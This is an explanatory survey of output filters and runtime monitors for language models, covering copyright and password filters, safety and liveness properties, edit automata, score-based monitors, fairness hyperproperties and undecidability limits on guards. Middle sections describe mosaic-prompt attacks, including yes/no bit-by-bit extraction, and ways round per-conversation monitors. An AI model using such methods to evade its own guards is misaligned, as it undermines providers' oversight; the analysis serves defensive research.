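MemFree can work better than the early results suggest if someone lists the right works. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, tested it on a model that had memorised passages from copyrighted books. The filter reduced the share of the passages' words that came out in nearly verbatim stretches of at least 20 words from 42% to 2%. This is compatible with Ippolito and colleagues' finding that MemFree made most copied outputs much less similar to the original. A forced change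 often leads the model away from the memorised passage, and near-copies appear when it does not. Vijayavallabh notes that the filter does not protect works that nobody has listed.

Some rules about copying apply to an author's style rather than to particular passages. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 ChatGPT was turning down requests to imitate well-known writers, living or dead. A good imitation of Ernest Hemingway may not share any sentences with his books, so a filter would miss it whether it matched his exact sentences or allowed a limited number of changes to them.

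### When the string itself is the harm

MemFree worked exactly as specified, and the names filter apparently did too. They fell short because the outputs that contain a listed string are not the same as the outputs that cause the harms in question. Defamation depends on what a text claims about someone, and a reader can recognise a copied page even if every line has a misprint.

For a leaked password, the listed string is much closer to the harm. Suppose a company's model has memorised the password "vK7-qTz9-Lw2x" from a training document. The harm occurs when a stranger reads the password and logs in. The login page, like the filter, requires an exact match, so a version with two letters swapped will not open the account. Hardly any innocent text contains this string, whereas a filter for the password "dragon" would also block fairy tales.

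Such a filter also takes little compute and is easy to audit. Vijayavallabh found that MemFree, loaded with the protected works, did not intervene on any of 850 ordinary prompts. An auditor with the list can work out which texts the filter blocks without running the model, and can test each entry. Ippolito and colleagues warn of a false sense of privacy, but they regard exact matching as an efficient test for obvious cases of memorisation.

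A password filter still misses passwords that the company doesn't know have leaked, and passwords written with a space between the characters. As with card numbers, masking only the last character would leave the rest visible, so the company should withhold the whole reply before any of the password appears on the screen. Deleting visible text, as ChatGPT did with "David Mayer", doesn't help if someone has already read it.

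## Which harms can be judged from one output while it is being written?

A program can judge a harm while the model is still writing if the harm always shows in the text so far and nothing later can undo it. A printed card number meets this condition, but a false medical claim does not, because the next sentence may say the claim is false. Some harms, such as worse advice for applicants with foreign names, may not show in any single output, even a finished one.

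Chatbots usually display a reply while the model writes it. A guard that reads only finished outputs makes the user wait for the whole reply, whereas a monitor reads the output step by step and can stop it partway. The study of such monitors is called runtime verification. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) contrasts it with analysing in advance everything a system could do. A monitor needs only the behaviour it observes. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that this suits language models, whose internal reasoning is too opaque to verify beforehand.

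### Safety and liveness

A trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run. For a chatbot's reply, the steps are tokens. A property is the set of traces that follow some rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines two kinds of property. A safety property rules out some bad thing, and a liveness property requires some good thing to happen eventually.

Alpern and Schneider treat every trace as infinite, and let a run that ends repeat its last state for ever. A reply fits this scheme if the end marker repeats for ever after the last word. Let Σ* be the set of finite token sequences and Σ^ω the set of infinite ones, and let σᵢ be the first i tokens of the trace σ. Then P is a safety property if

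∀σ ∈ Σ^ω: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β ∈ Σ^ω: σᵢβ ∉ P.

In words, every trace that breaks the rule has a beginning after which no continuation β can repair the damage. P is a liveness property if

∀α ∈ Σ* ∃β ∈ Σ^ω: αβ ∈ P.

In words, every finite beginning α has some continuation that satisfies the rule.

"The reply never contains a valid card number" is a safety property, because a reply that violates it does so at a particular digit, and no later text can undo the violation. The formal term is unrelated to harmlessness. "Every word of the reply is an insult" is also a safety property, since one polite word violates it permanently.

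The rule "every mention of suicide is followed by a helpline number" is a liveness property because a text can always go on to give the number, however it begins. A chatbot's reply can still do so until the end marker, so a monitor cannot judge the rule before then.

Many rules are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Suppose a bank requires each reply to contain a risk warning and to name no product before it. This rule combines a safety property (no product name appears before the warning) with a liveness property (a warning eventually appears).

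Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let C be the set of traces whose every beginning can be continued into a trace in P. C is a safety property because any trace outside it has a beginning that cannot be continued into a trace in P. Let L contain all traces in P and all traces outside C. The traces in both C and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning can be continued into a trace in P, that trace is in L. If it cannot, all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L.

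For the bank's rule, C is the ban on early product names. A monitor can check the ban word by word, but it may have to wait until the end of the output to find out whether the warning is missing.

### When a verdict becomes certain

Bollig's monitors give one of three verdicts after each step: true, false or "?", which means that the steps so far don't settle whether the rule is followed. "False" is justified after a bad prefix, a beginning whose every continuation breaks the rule. "True" is justified after a good prefix, whose every continuation follows the rule. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) also defines ugly prefixes, which no finite continuation can turn into a good or bad prefix, so a monitor can only answer "?" from then on.

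In the classical definition, a property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) describes weak monitorability, which requires only that at least one prefix is not ugly. Suppose an endless news feed must open with a disclaimer and keep repeating it forever. If the feed opens with anything else, the verdict is immediately false. If it opens correctly, the prefix is ugly, because no finite continuation can settle whether the repetitions will go on forever. The rule is therefore weakly monitorable but not classically monitorable.

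The helpline rule is not monitorable in either sense for an endless feed, because the number can always come later and a new mention can always follow it. But if a reply ends, every rule about the text can be decided at the end marker, so no prefix is ugly. Monitorability therefore guarantees little for chatbots, because the verdict may come only after the user has read everything. The table shows how early each verdict can become certain.

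| Rule for a reply | Broken | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No valid card number | at the number's last digit | at the end marker |
| Contains a risk warning | at the end marker | when the warning is complete |
| A helpline number follows every mention of suicide | at the end marker | at the end marker |

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves a general version of the first two rows. Every safety property has a bad prefix unless it permits all traces. A property is a "guarantee" property if every trace it permits has a finite beginning that is enough to establish that the property holds. Every guarantee property has a good prefix unless it permits no traces.

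### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the output

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property.

The proof depends on what the monitor can observe. The monitor observes only one run, so the rule must be one that each run follows or breaks by itself. It cannot observe later steps, and the program may end at any moment, so it must reject any beginning that would break the rule if the run ended there, even if a continuation would have satisfied the rule. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps.

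A monitor can enforce a rule by stopping the model only if every continuation of a forbidden text is also forbidden, because a reply that has been cut short is still a reply and must itself obey the rule. The helpline rule fails this test. "Many people have thoughts of suicide" breaks the rule by itself but becomes acceptable once a helpline number follows. If the monitor stops the model after that sentence, the user receives a reply that the rule forbids.

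A deadline lets a monitor enforce a rule about helpline numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that the user gets one. "No more than 50 words may pass after a mention without a helpline number" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by stopping the model after the fiftieth word if no number has appeared. Schneider describes the same problem in online shopping. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block every action by the seller except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing.

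Such a monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after it stops the program.

Schneider represents these monitors as security automata, which resemble finite automata but may have infinitely many states. Two states are enough to forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file, one for before the first read and one for after. The automata for "attack at dawn" and for card numbers work the same way. Schneider expected practical security rules to need only modest memory.

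### Holding text back or adding to it

A monitor can do more if it can change the output as well as stop it. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can suppress a program's steps, insert steps of their own, or do both. They call the most powerful kind, which can do both, edit automata.

What these monitors can enforce depends on how soon they must release the program's steps. Ligatti and colleagues proved that even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if any sequence of steps may be a complete run and the monitor must release each acceptable step before it sees the next. If the steps so far break the rule, the monitor must change them in case the run ends there. But if later steps would have made the run permissible, the monitor has altered a run it should have left alone.

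If the monitor may delay output, an edit automaton can enforce any computable property of finite outputs, meaning any rule for which an algorithm can decide whether an output is permitted. Some rules have no such algorithm. The automaton withholds tokens until the output so far follows the rule, then releases them. A permitted output reaches the user unchanged, and a forbidden one is cut back to its longest permitted beginning.

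A medical chatbot that must not assert that bleach cures the flu might write, "Bleach cures the flu. A website made this claim last week, and following its advice could kill you." The first sentence alone breaks the rule, but the whole reply is a useful warning. A monitor that has to decide after the first sentence must either block the warning or risk the model ending there or going on to recommend a dose. Holding the first sentence back until the second arrives avoids both problems but slightly delays the reply.

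The monitor has to delay output until later text can no longer change the verdict, so the length of the delay depends on the harm. For card numbers, it only needs to hold back each run of digits until it can check whether the run contains a valid number. Users would hardly notice, and none of the number's digits would leak. But an essay may present a conspiracy theory for three paragraphs and refute it in the fourth, so the monitor would have to hold back the first three.

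A provider can shorten the delay by enforcing a stricter rule that requires a rejection to come before the claim, as in "A website falsely claims that bleach cures the flu." Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may block runs that the original permits. Here it would block every essay that presents a theory before refuting it.

A monitor can also add text. It can display each word immediately and wait for the end marker, which shows that the reply is complete. If the reply mentions suicide but gives no helpline number, the monitor can insert the number before the reply closes. Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor that can insert text can enforce a rule this way if every unfinished text either has an addition that makes it acceptable or is already beyond repair.

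The same method could add "This claim is false" to a reply about bleach. The reply would then satisfy a rule about finished replies, but someone who stops reading after the first sentence would never see the correction. Unlike a helpline number, which is still useful when it comes late, the correction may come after the user has acted on the claim.

Waiting can fail when a run never ends. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended their results to infinite runs, showing that edit automata can enforce any "renewal property" that permits the empty run, provided an algorithm can decide which finite runs the property permits. A renewal property permits an infinite run exactly when it permits infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings.

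Suppose every question raised in an endless public feed must be answered there, and a new question always appears before the last one is answered. Every question eventually gets an answer, but at least one is open at every moment after the first, so a monitor that waits until none is open would never release anything. This problem does not arise for a reply of limited length, because every property of finite runs is a renewal property. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor also cannot hold back an email if the program needs the recipient's answer to continue, which matters more for agents than for chat.

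### Monitors that rely on a score

No exact test exists for whether a passage asserts a claim or refutes it, so practical monitors use scores from a second model. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple design in which a second model estimates, after each step, how likely the output is to be acceptable. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled examples, so that the share of acceptable outputs that trigger an alarm stays below a chosen level.

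Once this monitor raises an alarm, the alarm stays on, so every continuation of a flagged text is flagged too. The outputs it passes therefore form a safety property in the formal sense, whatever harm the score is meant to measure. If a dip in the score at "Bleach cures the flu" triggers the alarm, the text stays flagged even if the next sentence would have raised the score again.

When the simple monitor caught a wrong mathematical solution in tests, it did so about halfway through the solution on average. More complex monitors caught more wrong solutions, but much later. With a target of at most about 30% false alarms, monitors caught more than 90% of one model's wrong solutions when their scores came from a separate checking model, but only about half when the scores came from the token probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions.

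The tests on harmful text showed a similar difference. Monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in a dataset for which the scoring model had learned to judge individual tokens. Monitors using Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% in conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful replies.

Ferrando suggests that monitors could also predict how an output will continue. A monitor that predicted a refutation could display the claim about bleach immediately. This removes the delay, but a wrong prediction lets the harmful claim through, so the provider again accepts more errors in exchange for less delay.

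### Harms that show only when runs are compared

Suppose Emma Clark and Fatima Hassan send a chatbot the same CV and ask what salary to request. The chatbot tells Emma to ask for £48,000 and Fatima to ask for £42,000. Either figure could be sensible advice, and neither reply mentions the other applicant. The unfairness is in the difference between the replies, so a monitor that reads only one conversation cannot detect it, even if it reads the whole conversation.

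No set of forbidden conversations can express the rule either. A chatbot that recommends £48,000 to both women treats them equally, and so does one that recommends £42,000 to both. To allow both chatbots, the set must leave out all four conversations (each woman with each figure), so it also allows a chatbot that recommends £48,000 to Emma and £42,000 to Fatima.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced a kind of rule that can make the distinction. A property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's whole set of traces is one of the permitted sets. If T is the set of all conversations that a chatbot can produce, the rule for the applicants is:

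For all t and t′ in T, if the requests in t and t′ differ only in the name, then t and t′ contain the same advice.

Clarkson and Schneider give a rule of the same form for computer security. If two runs look alike at the start to a user without access to secrets, they must keep looking alike to that user. Otherwise, the user could learn about the secrets from the difference.

Clarkson and Schneider also extend safety to hyperproperties. A rule is k-safe if every violation can be shown with at most k finite traces and no further traces can undo it. The salary rule is 2-safe because two conversations are enough to show a violation. They proved that checking a k-safe rule on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of the system running side by side.

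When Fatima asks for advice, a provider can run the model a second time with the name changed to "Emma Clark" and compare the two replies before showing either. This roughly doubles the computation required. Comparing salary figures is easy, but comparing encouragement or tone is much harder.

Random sampling complicates the test, because a model may give Emma £48,000 one day and £42,000 the next. The provider can switch off the randomness, or require only that the average advice is the same for both names. The rule about averages is still a hyperproperty, but no finite number of conversations can prove that a model violates it. Clarkson and Schneider make this point about average response times, where enough fast runs could bring down the average however slow the earlier runs were. Repeated tests can provide strong statistical evidence of unequal treatment, but not the certainty that a printed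 card number gives.

Filtering can even create a violation. Suppose the rule requires only that each applicant could receive any advice the other could, and the model recommends either £42,000 or £48,000 at random to each. If a faulty filter blocks the higher figure only in replies that contain Fatima's name, Emma can still receive either figure but Fatima only the lower one. This breaks the rule, although each reply that gets through is acceptable by itself. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing traces from a system can break a hyperproperty, even though it never breaks a rule about single traces.

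### Harm assembled from permitted answers

A user can also combine several harmless outputs into a harmful one. Glukhov and colleagues call requests for the separate parts "mosaic prompts". Their examples are malicious programs whose individual functions also have ordinary uses. The user asks for each function in a new conversation and joins them afterwards. A filter applied to one conversation has only a routine programming task to check, because the user's plan for joining the parts never appears there.

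Glukhov and colleagues take this argument to an extreme with a filter that permits only two outputs, "yes" and "no". A computer stores text as a sequence of ones and zeros, so a user could ask for one digit at a time, with "yes" for one and "no" for zero. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 8,000 questions. They conclude that a filter on outputs alone can rule out this attack only if it permits a single output. The attack works only if the model follows such instructions reliably and the provider does not block the questions. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues thought GPT-4 would struggle with the task but later models might manage it.

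The argument does not imply that every harmless answer is dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the user has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. If a chatbot names letters of the alphabet, a user who can arrange them into a forbidden text must already know the text, so the chatbot has taught them nothing. How much a mosaic adds to what the user knew has to be judged case by case.

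### Treating a user's sessions as one trace

A provider can respond by joining all of a user's conversations into one trace. Suppose a chatbot may reveal a private person's town, street or house number, but must never give the same user all three. If it gives each detail in a separate conversation, each conversation is permitted on its own. In the joined trace, the third detail completes a bad prefix, so the rule becomes a safety property and a monitor can block that answer. For each user and each private person, the automaton needs seven states, one for each possible set of zero, one or two details already given.

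Clarkson and Schneider analyse a similar case, in which a system splits a secret into k shares and must not output all of them across its runs. The rule is k-safe, since k runs are enough to prove a violation. It is easy to state because the designer of the system knows what the shares are. A harmful program has no fixed list of parts, and a user can divide it in ways the provider has not foreseen. The monitor then has to judge, from the meaning of the collected answers, what they could be combined to make.

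The joined trace also has to be complete. Schneider's theory assumes that a monitor sees every relevant step, but a user can open a second account, share the work with a friend, or ask another company's model some of the questions. A user can also run two conversations at once and get a missing detail from each, unless the monitor updates a shared record before it releases either answer. The provider has to keep that record of what people asked for as long as the details remain useful, perhaps for years.

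Glukhov and colleagues left such "global" checks out of their main analysis, though they expected mosaic prompts to remain a problem even with these checks. They recommend that providers borrow from computer security by monitoring users and controlling access. With access control, a provider decides in advance which users and sources of input to trust with which tools and data. It can then limit what an untrusted user obtains without recognising every combination of answers, but it has to verify who its users are.

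Joining each user's records would not reveal the unequal salary advice, because Emma and Fatima are different users. The provider would have to compare records across users, and it would rarely find two requests that differ only in the name. Running the model again with a different name produces the second answer needed for the comparison without using anyone else's records.

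## Does Rice's theorem make harmful output undecidable?

Rice's theorem makes one kind of harmful output undecidable, namely programs that do damage when run. No algorithm can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will delete the user's files, for example. A checker can still be right about any particular program, and the theorem does not cover text that is harmful in itself, such as insults or leaked addresses. The theorem matters for language models because they write a lot of code, and people often run it without reading it.

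Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. It concerns the semantic properties of programs, which are those that depend on what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples, such as whether a program accepts at least one input, and whether it accepts exactly one, as a password checker does.

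### A script that may never reach its last line

The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose that a program called HALTS answered this correctly for every program. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) describes a second program that runs HALTS on its own text, then loops for ever if HALTS predicts that it will stop, and stops if HALTS predicts that it will loop for ever. HALTS is wrong in both cases, so HALTS cannot exist.

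Now suppose that a chatbot writes this script for a user:

```
n = 1
while not is_sum_of_four_fifth_powers(n ** 5):
    n = n + 1
delete_all_files()
```

The script tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a fifth power that is the sum of four smaller fifth powers, then deletes the user's files. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no such number exists, in which case the script would search forever and do no damage. In 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, so the script deletes the files when n reaches 144. If it looked instead for a cube that is the sum of two smaller cubes, the files would be safe, because Euler proved that there is none. A checker has to get the mathematics right to tell which of these nearly identical scripts deletes the files.

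Any other computation can take the place of the search. Suppose a checker could decide for every script whether it deletes files. To find out whether a program e halts when given its own text as input, we could write a script that simulates e on that input and then deletes all files. The script would delete the files if and only if e halts, so the checker could tell us whether e halts without anyone running the script. Since no algorithm can do this for every e, the checker cannot exist.

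The simulation must have no side effects. If e deleted some files and then ran forever, the checker would correctly report a deletion even though e never halts. Evans prevents this by redirecting the simulated program's writes to temporary copies of the files, which the script later discards.

### The proof for every policy on what programs do

Amer and colleagues prove the same result for a much wider class of policies. They model a program as a machine that performs actions, such as sending a command to a device or writing a symbol to a file. A program's trace on an input is the sequence of actions it performs, and its behaviour is the mapping from inputs to traces. A policy is "behavioural" if it treats programs with the same behaviour alike. By their version of Rice's theorem, every behavioural policy that forbids some programs and permits others is undecidable.

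Rice's original theorem is about the result a program returns, so it does not cover a script that deletes the files and then runs forever without returning anything. Amer and colleagues use traces for this reason.

Most policies permit a program that does nothing. Given such a policy, let q be any program it forbids. For each program e, let f(e) be the program that simulates e on e's own text without performing any actions, then behaves like q if the simulation ends. If e halts on its own text, f(e) does exactly what q does, so the policy forbids it. If e never halts on its own text, f(e) does nothing, so the policy permits it. An algorithm that decided the policy could therefore decide the halting problem.

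A company might instead require every script to write a log entry, which forbids scripts that do nothing. The same proof works if we choose a permitted program as q, so that f(e) is permitted exactly when e halts.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a rule such as "the script must not delete a file within its first million steps". This rule is not behavioural, because two scripts can delete the same file, one after ten steps and the other after two million, and only the first breaks the rule. A checker can test whether a script follows the rule by running it in isolation for a million steps.

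### Earlier uses of the argument

Computer scientists have used this reasoning against many kinds of checker for forty years. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describes a "contradictory virus" that runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it, so either verdict is wrong. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concludes that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. Cohen's precise definition of a virus, which is any program that modifies another to include a version of itself, also covers some harmless programs, such as a compiler that compiles a new version of itself.

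Alfonseca and colleagues applied the argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Their program HaltHarm runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people, so an algorithm that recognised every harmful program would solve the halting problem. Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to filtering language model outputs, since an output can be malware. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory, but point to virus detection as evidence that checking what programs do is hard in practice too.

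In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) proved that no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether all its outputs meet a given standard. They write that their article rephrases established theorems and that its contribution is the interpretation.

### Why no guard can be exact for an undecidable policy

Amer and colleagues prove that for a "full" model, one that can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. So an undecidable policy has no exact guard for such a model. The step from an exact guard to a decidable policy needs care, because a guard reads the prompt as well as the output and may block a text after one prompt but pass it after another.

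Suppose that an exact guard exists, and that someone wants to know whether the policy forbids a text w. An algorithm can find out in three steps:

1. It tries every combination of a prompt and a random seed, in a fixed order, until the model produces w. This search always ends, because a full model can produce every string.
2. It gives the guard w and the prompt that produced it.
3. It reports the guard's verdict, which is correct because the guard is exact.

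This algorithm decides the policy. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard, whatever the guard is made of.

Correcting a guard's mistakes as users report them will never make it exact. If the algorithm above gave the wrong answer for only finitely many outputs, an engineer could list the right answers for those outputs in a table and have the algorithm check the table first. The algorithm would then decide the policy, which is impossible. Every guard for an undecidable policy is therefore wrong about infinitely many outputs. A sound guard's only mistakes are permitted outputs that it blocks, so it blocks infinitely many of them, and a permissive guard likewise passes infinitely many forbidden outputs.

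The ban on deleting files is unenforceable in this sense even if the model is not full, as long as it can write every script of the form "simulate e, then delete all files". Real models stop at a length limit, so they cannot write all of these scripts and the theorem does not apply to them directly. The theorem also counts strings, so it gives no error rate for the outputs that people actually request.

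Letting a guard make random choices does not help. A language model that judges outputs may sample its verdict and answer differently each time, but Amer and colleagues prove that every such guard gets some output wrong with a probability of at least one half. If the guard always finishes, an algorithm can follow every possible sequence of random choices and calculate exactly how likely the guard is to block a given output. If the guard were right more than half the time on every output, its more likely verdict would always be correct, and calculating that verdict would give an exact guard.

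Also, no algorithm can decide for every guard whether it is sound, even for a policy as simple as the ban on "attack at dawn". For any program e, we can build a guard that passes a text exactly when e halts within as many steps as the text has symbols. If e never halts, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If e halts after 5,000 steps, the guard passes every text of 5,000 symbols or more, including some that contain the phrase, so it is unsound. Deciding soundness for every guard would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This means a regulator cannot have a tool that correctly checks every guard a company might submit, but engineers can still prove that particular guards are sound, such as the four-state automaton.

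### Scripts, arithmetic and perfectly obedient readers

Amer and colleagues apply the theorem to three policies, which differ in what a program could list. A program can list all the scripts that delete files. It runs the first script for one step, then the first two for two steps each, and so on, and reports each script that deletes something, so every harmful script eventually appears on the list. No program can list exactly the harmless scripts. If one could, a checker could run both listing programs until a given script appeared on one of the lists. This would decide the policy, which the theorem rules out.

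This also limits a provider that trains its model to write only harmless scripts instead of using a guard. A program can list everything the model can write by running it on every combination of prompt and seed. If the model could write all but finitely many harmless scripts, adding the missing ones to that list would give a complete list of harmless scripts, which no program can produce. If a model never writes a harmful script, there are therefore infinitely many harmless scripts that it cannot write.

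For false statements of arithmetic, neither list exists. Statements of arithmetic are about whole numbers and use addition, multiplication and logical words such as "every" and "not", for example "no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes". A theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 implies that no program can list all the true statements and no false ones. No program can list exactly the false ones either, because putting "it is not the case that" in front of each would give a list of the true ones. A guard therefore cannot block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one, even though the meaning of these statements is not in dispute.

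The impossibility comes from requiring a guard to check every possible statement. A guard can check any claim like "57 × 23 = 1,311" by doing the multiplication. The theorem also has no bearing on whether a chatbot gives a museum's correct opening hours, which depends on having up-to-date information.

The third policy concerns harm done by whoever receives the output. Amer and colleagues define an "instructable" recipient, who can receive any program as a message and carries it out exactly, however long it takes. Suppose the message is "Follow the steps of program e until it stops, and then open the valve." The recipient opens the valve if and only if e halts, so no algorithm can decide which messages lead to harm.

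A real person would lose patience or make a mistake long before a difficult program finished, so Amer and colleagues write that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. The result also does not automatically apply to AI agents that obey instructions hidden in a document, because being easy to mislead does not mean an agent can carry out every possible program without error.

The table compares these policies with a list of banned phrases. A policy is decidable exactly if a program can produce both lists.

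| Forbidden outputs | Can a program list the forbidden ones? | Can a program list the permitted ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a banned phrase | yes | yes |
| Scripts that delete files | yes | no |
| Messages that lead an instructable recipient to do harm | yes, if the recipient is itself a program | no |
| False statements of arithmetic | no | no |

### Harms that the theorem does not cover

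Showing that another policy is undecidable requires a reduction, which here means a method for turning every program e into a text that breaks the policy if and only if e halts. For a policy against insults, one might try "You are an idiot if the following program halts", followed by the program. This fails because readers would decide whether to take offence without running the program.

A reduction for privacy is possible, but only under an extreme definition of a leak. A text might contain a program that stores someone's address in scrambled form, simulates e, and prints the address if the simulation halts. If the policy forbids every text from which the recipient could ever compute the address, no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks it. If the policy counts only what the recipient's computer could work out in a day, a checker can run the program for as many steps as that computer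 could run in a day. A reduction for persuasion would need readers whose beliefs depended on whether arbitrary programs halt. A filter for insults or manipulation may still perform badly, but because of vague definitions and missing context rather than undecidability.

Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is intelligent. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) raises a similar objection, arguing that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait. Fox concludes that it is not necessarily impossible to decide whether machines are intelligent, contained or moral.

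No single output is undecidable either. For any one script, a program that always prints "harmful" or one that always prints "harmless" gives the right answer, although people may not know which. Undecidability means that no single method gives the right answer for every script in an infinite set. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge University, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. CSER compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement.

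Alfonseca and colleagues give an example in which people later settled the hard cases one by one. A "busy beaver" is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as possible for its number of states before halting. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. In 2021, experts still believed that about 40 five-state machines ran for ever but could not prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

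### Claims that safe AI is impossible

Some writers draw much larger conclusions. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the article by Alfonseca and colleagues, calls it "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem that perfect alignment of AI agents with human values is mathematically impossible. According to ScienceBlog, if such an argument is right, researchers who assume alignment is achievable in principle are working towards "a target that doesn't exist".

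These conclusions depend on what counts as control. Alfonseca and colleagues write that "total" containment is impossible, but concede that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the article, included neither this concession nor the word "total" in its main claim. The philosopher Sawsan Haider also concludes that containment is impossible, but defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. People do not expect this of bridges, medicines or other people. A system with an error rate of one in a trillion would fail Haider's standard, although most people would call it safe.

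A proof can also be about predicting a model's output, which a filter does not have to do because it reads the output. Noetic Engines' *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) considers an "oracle" that could tell whether any given language model will ever advocate violence. The essay constructs a model that simulates a program, writes a harmless sentence after each step, and writes a violent one if the program halts. The oracle could solve the halting problem by checking such models, so it cannot exist. But a filter could block the violent sentence as soon as it appeared, even if nobody could tell in advance whether it ever would. The essay advises against giving up, because most researchers aim to reduce risk rather than achieve perfection.

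Melo and colleagues base a design on this difference. A judge program checks every model output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard reply. The combined system always satisfies the judge, even if no one can verify the model alone. This works only if the model always finishes, so that there is an output to judge, and if the judge is computable. The theorem of Amer and colleagues makes the second condition a strong assumption, because no computable judge can be exact for an undecidable policy.

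Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that nobody needs to check every program. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program on any input, which would mean that predicting it requires predicting all programs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

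The assumption is realistic, since today's coding agents run scripts that they or their users have written. But a system that could run any program still runs only some of them, and its owner can restrict which ones and for how long. CSER nevertheless regards unforeseen consequences as a serious source of risk, because a complex program can have them even when no theorem makes them impossible to predict.

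### How to check scripts anyway

A provider can require scripts in a language whose programs always finish. Such a language could ban "while" loops and procedures that call themselves, and require every loop to state its number of repetitions before it starts. A guard can then work out an upper limit on a script's running time from its text, and run the script in isolation to see what it does. Constrained decoding can force the model to use such a language, because a grammar can leave out the other kinds of loop. Amer and colleagues point out that restricting only the format would not help if the scripts could still compute the same things.

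Running a script shows only what it does on one input, and a script with four nested loops of a billion repetitions each would take longer than the age of the universe. Many useful programs still fit these limits. A commenter on the forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* notes that in the programming languages Idris and Coq, every program that passes the type checker is certain to halt. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restrictions like these would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. Even if they are right, a provider can restrict the scripts that its chatbot writes for customers.

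Melo and colleagues observe that standard neural networks already meet the condition, since they perform a fixed amount of computation for each input. Testing all 2^L inputs of L bits could in theory verify that a network always satisfies a judge, but this is impractical for large L. The guarantee no longer holds when an agent runs the model in a loop until it decides that it has finished, but limiting the number of rounds restores it.

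The provider can also demand a proof. The model writes a script together with a formal proof that the script never deletes a file outside its own folder, and the guard passes the script only if every step of the proof follows from fixed rules. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it takes great ingenuity, so the provider doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. Engineers have used similar proofs to verify a complete operating-system kernel, the central program of a computer. But for any fixed set of reliable rules, some harmless scripts have no proof. If they all had one, a program could list every harmless script by generating all possible proofs in turn, and no program can list every harmless script.

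A guard can also catch every forbidden script by overestimating what a script might do. It could assume that every loop may end and that either branch of every "if" may run, and block the script if any path leads to a forbidden command. This guard blocks the script about fifth powers, which does delete the files, but also the script about cubes, which never would. It also has to block scripts that assemble a command from pieces of text and then run it, unless it can work out what the command will be.

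More detailed estimates produce fewer false alarms. If a script sets n to 5 and deletes a file only if n is greater than 10, a guard that tracks each variable's possible range can rule out the deletion. This approach, called abstract interpretation, can handle scripts in ordinary programming languages.

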